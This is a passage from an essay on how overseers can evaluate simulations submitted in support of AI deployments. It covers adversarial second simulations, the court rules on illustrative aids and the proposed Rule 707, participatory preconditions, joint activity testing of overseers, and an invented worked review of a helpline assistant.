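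The last requirement is a second simulation by someone with a different interest, such as a patients' group or a rival firm. Epidemic forecasting provides good evidence that combining forecasts from independent teams helps, but those teams weren't on opposing sides, so it doesn't show whether opposed interests help. The argument for opposed interests is that a developer and a critic are unlikely to make the same convenient choices.

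Averaging the two results can hide the disagreement between them. Suppose the developer's 95% interval is 8 to 12 incidents and the critic's is 28 to 32. Averaging the endpoints gives 18 to 22, a narrow range that neither side predicted. If the overseer instead gives each simulation a 50% chance of being right, the combined range is about 8 to 32, with little probability in the middle. The Scenario Modeling Hub adopted a version of this method because it preserves disagreement, and found that it outperformed the alternatives the hub tested.

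A second simulation is probably the most expensive requirement, and the critic needs access to the system. Two simulations built on the same language model may share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. As in the shopping experiments, the candidate system's own claims should not influence the outcome of either simulation.

### How courts treat animations and simulations

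American federal courts apply different rules to an animation depending on its purpose. Rule 107 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers illustrative aids, which help jurors understand testimony or an argument but don't prove anything themselves. The rule took effect in December 2024, according to *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* (Glover, Patel and Yu, 2025). The committee's note in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* lists computer simulations among its examples of illustrative aids.

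A judge may allow an illustrative aid unless dangers such as misleading the jury substantially outweigh its usefulness. Jurors may not take the aid into their deliberations unless all parties agree or the judge finds good cause. According to the note, one danger is that an aid may look like real evidence of a disputed event. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 107. Illustrative Aids* (2026) adopts the same restrictions for that state.

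A simulation that a party offers as proof has to meet stricter standards. If an expert relies on it, Rule 702 requires sufficient facts, reliable methods and reliable application of those methods to the case. But Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when a party presents an AI system's output without an expert, for example through a technician who only ran the system. The proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to that output.

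Rule 707 is not in force. The committee that drafts the evidence rules published it for comment in August 2025 and revised it at a meeting in May 2026. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) says the committee decided not to send the revised version forward and planned to have technical and legal experts examine it in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

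The revised draft is still a useful checklist. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, and the other side would get notice. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have access. If nobody can explain how a system works, a party may still get the output admitted by using an expert and validation studies to show a low error rate.

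Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some wanted to require an expert every time, and others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough.

Overseers could borrow the distinction between illustration and proof. A developer would have to declare whether each simulation is meant as illustration or proof, and the review board would leave illustrations out of the file it uses to decide. The small mock-juror study of illustrations suggested that a label alone may not be enough. Not showing illustrations to the board at all seems more promising, although nobody appears to have tested this on overseers.

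### Three preconditions for simulating people

Courts ask mainly whether a simulation is reliable. Luo and colleagues also ask who might suffer from its use. An accurate crowd model could help officials evacuate a stadium or help an attacker cause the most harm there. Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for letting simulated populations inform consequential decisions.

An overseer should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Historical data on such groups may reflect discriminatory policy, so a model that matches the data can repeat the discrimination. Luo and colleagues want developers to validate these simulations against what communities report, calibrate them with data gathered with those communities, and disclose which differences within a group the model can't capture. If developers can't do this, the policy record should state prominently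 that the simulation doesn't apply to that group.

The second precondition is that the populations being simulated participate. Before anyone builds the model, the people affected should help choose which scenarios and outcomes it will cover. After it runs, they should get the results in plain language and a formal chance to contest them.

The third is accountability. The official record should name who made each important choice, affected people should have a way to challenge the simulation's use, and whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. Luo and colleagues also want developers to maintain up-to-date public reports on how they built and validated a simulation, who should interpret it, and where it succeeded or failed.

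One objection is that such demands would stop useful exploration. The emergency planners were looking at a rough draft when they noticed that their simulated stadium had no families in it. If the researchers had needed formal consultation and independent validation before showing the draft to anyone, the planners might never have seen it. The burden would also fall hardest on small agencies, whose officials would go back to relying on unvalidated mental models.

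Luo and colleagues offer a partial answer, because their limits apply to consequential decisions rather than to the technology itself. But their second rule, "do not simulate", would also forbid a private first sketch if taken literally. A reasonable compromise would let officials explore freely but forbid them to cite an exploratory run to support a decision until someone has repeated it under the full requirements.

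Their standard for validation is more questionable, because they treat any divergence between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model. Residents will often know better than the modellers, but they can mispredict their own behaviour under a new policy, and they may disagree with each other. A divergence is a good reason to investigate whether the model or the reports are wrong.

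### Testing the overseer along with the simulation

A simulation can meet all these requirements and still make decisions worse if people rely on it when it is wrong. Joint activity testing measures this by giving people AI help that ranges from strong to poor and recording how well they perform. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) proposes this testing as a basis for deciding what to deploy.

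AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary by the method's developers, describes the experiment. About 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They worked with no AI help, a predicted chance of an emergency, AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or both the prediction and the notes.

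Participants were 53% to 67% better at separating emergencies from other cases than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. For example, if a nurse without AI rates emergencies 3 points more concerning than other cases, a 60% improvement widens that gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline removes the gap, and a 120% decline reverses it, so the nurse rates emergencies 0.6 points less concerning than other cases.

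Participants followed the AI system's misleading predictions even on some cases that nurses found easy without it. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference. The developers say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. They are promoting their own method, and only about a dozen participants were qualified nurses, but this is some of the closest evidence available on how an overseer might respond to a bad simulation.

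A regulator could run a similar test on overseers. It might collect 24 past deployments with known outcomes, half of them harmful, and disguise their names. Each overseer would review six cases with only a plain report, six with an accurate simulation added, six with a mediocre one and six with a misleading one. Rotating the assignments across overseers would put every case in every condition. Overseers would approve or stop each deployment and estimate how likely it was to cause harm, so the test would measure both discrimination and calibration.

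Suppose that overseers with plain reports stop harmful deployments 50 percentage points more often than harmless ones, and that accurate simulations raise this gap to 70 points while misleading ones reduce it to −10. Ignoring mediocre simulations, the simulations would help on average only if fewer than a quarter were misleading. Joint activity testing can't measure how often simulations mislead in practice, so the regulator would also need scored forecasts. The average could be favourable despite a rare disaster, so the developers recommend reporting the strong, mediocre and poor conditions separately.

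The same design could test the requirements. Half the overseers would see a misleading simulation alone, and half would see it with a naive baseline and the developer's past errors. Nobody seems to have tried this, so it is still an assumption that overseers would use the extra information well. Such tests are slow and expensive and need expert design, so they make more sense for a type of simulation that overseers will see repeatedly than for a single approval. They also have the missing-outcome problem, because the known cases would all be deployments that somebody approved.

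### One deployment, from submission to decision

This case and its numbers are invented. A city wants an AI assistant to take over a housing-benefit helpline that handles 200,000 conversations a month. The main danger is that it will tell eligible people they don't qualify. Existing staff make this mistake in 50 of every 100,000 conversations, at about the same rate in every language. The developer submits a film of a grateful tenant and a simulation that estimates the assistant would make the mistake in 25 of every 100,000 conversations.

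The reviewer classes the film as an illustration and leaves it out of the file. The list of assumptions shows that 5% of the simulated conversations were in languages other than English, compared with 20% on the helpline. The log shows 12 runs of 40,000 conversations each. The developer had reported the run with the fewest mistakes, which had 10. The average was 15 per run, or 37.5 per 100,000 conversations.

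The reviewer then asks for the results by language. The rate is 30 in English and 180 in other languages. With the helpline's real mix of languages, the overall rate would be 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 180 = 60, which is worse than the existing service.

The developer has checked eight earlier forecasts for similar assistants against real outcomes. Real rates were typically 1.5 times the forecast, and ranged from 0.8 to 3 times. Correcting for this raises the estimate to 90, with a range of 48 to 180. The correction doesn't count the same errors twice, because the earlier forecasts had already averaged all runs and used the right mix of languages. A tenants' charity runs its own simulation, with different test conversations and another company's model playing the callers, and gets 140.

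| Stage of the review | Mistakes per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| Developer's headline | 25 |
| Average of all 12 runs | 37.5 |
| With the helpline's mix of languages | 60 |
| Corrected by past errors | 90 |
| Charity's simulation | 140 |
| Existing service (naive baseline) | 50 |

At a rate of 90 per 100,000 conversations, the assistant would wrongly turn away 180 people a month, compared with 100 now. The reviewer could refuse the release, but the harm is reversible if someone phones the person back quickly, so the city runs a trial with 40,000 randomly chosen conversations. Before the trial, the reviewer records the forecast and rules out a full release if the assistant wrongly turns away 28 or more people. An assistant as good as the existing staff would average 20 such mistakes and reach the limit about 5% of the time. One with the forecast rate would average 36 and stay under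 the limit about 7% of the time.

Caseworkers check all 2,000 conversations in which the assistant told someone they didn't qualify. At ten minutes each, this takes about 333 hours. They find 31 mistakes across the full 40,000 conversations, a rate of 77.5 per 100,000, and phone the people affected. Twelve mistakes came from the 32,000 conversations in English, where the existing staff would have made about 16. The other 19 came from the 8,000 conversations in other languages, where staff would have made about 4.

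The reviewer approves the assistant for English, with the checks continuing, and rejects it for other languages. Chance could easily explain the difference between 12 and 16, so the reviewer bases the approval on the assistant being about as accurate as the staff and available at night. The difference between languages is more convincing because the simulation predicted it before the trial.

If these rates hold, the city will wrongly turn away about 80 people a month, compared with 100 under the old service and 155 if it had trusted the headline and released the assistant to everyone. The uncorrected forecast was 60 and the real rate was 77.5, so the reviewer enters a ratio of 1.3, real to forecast, in the developer's record.
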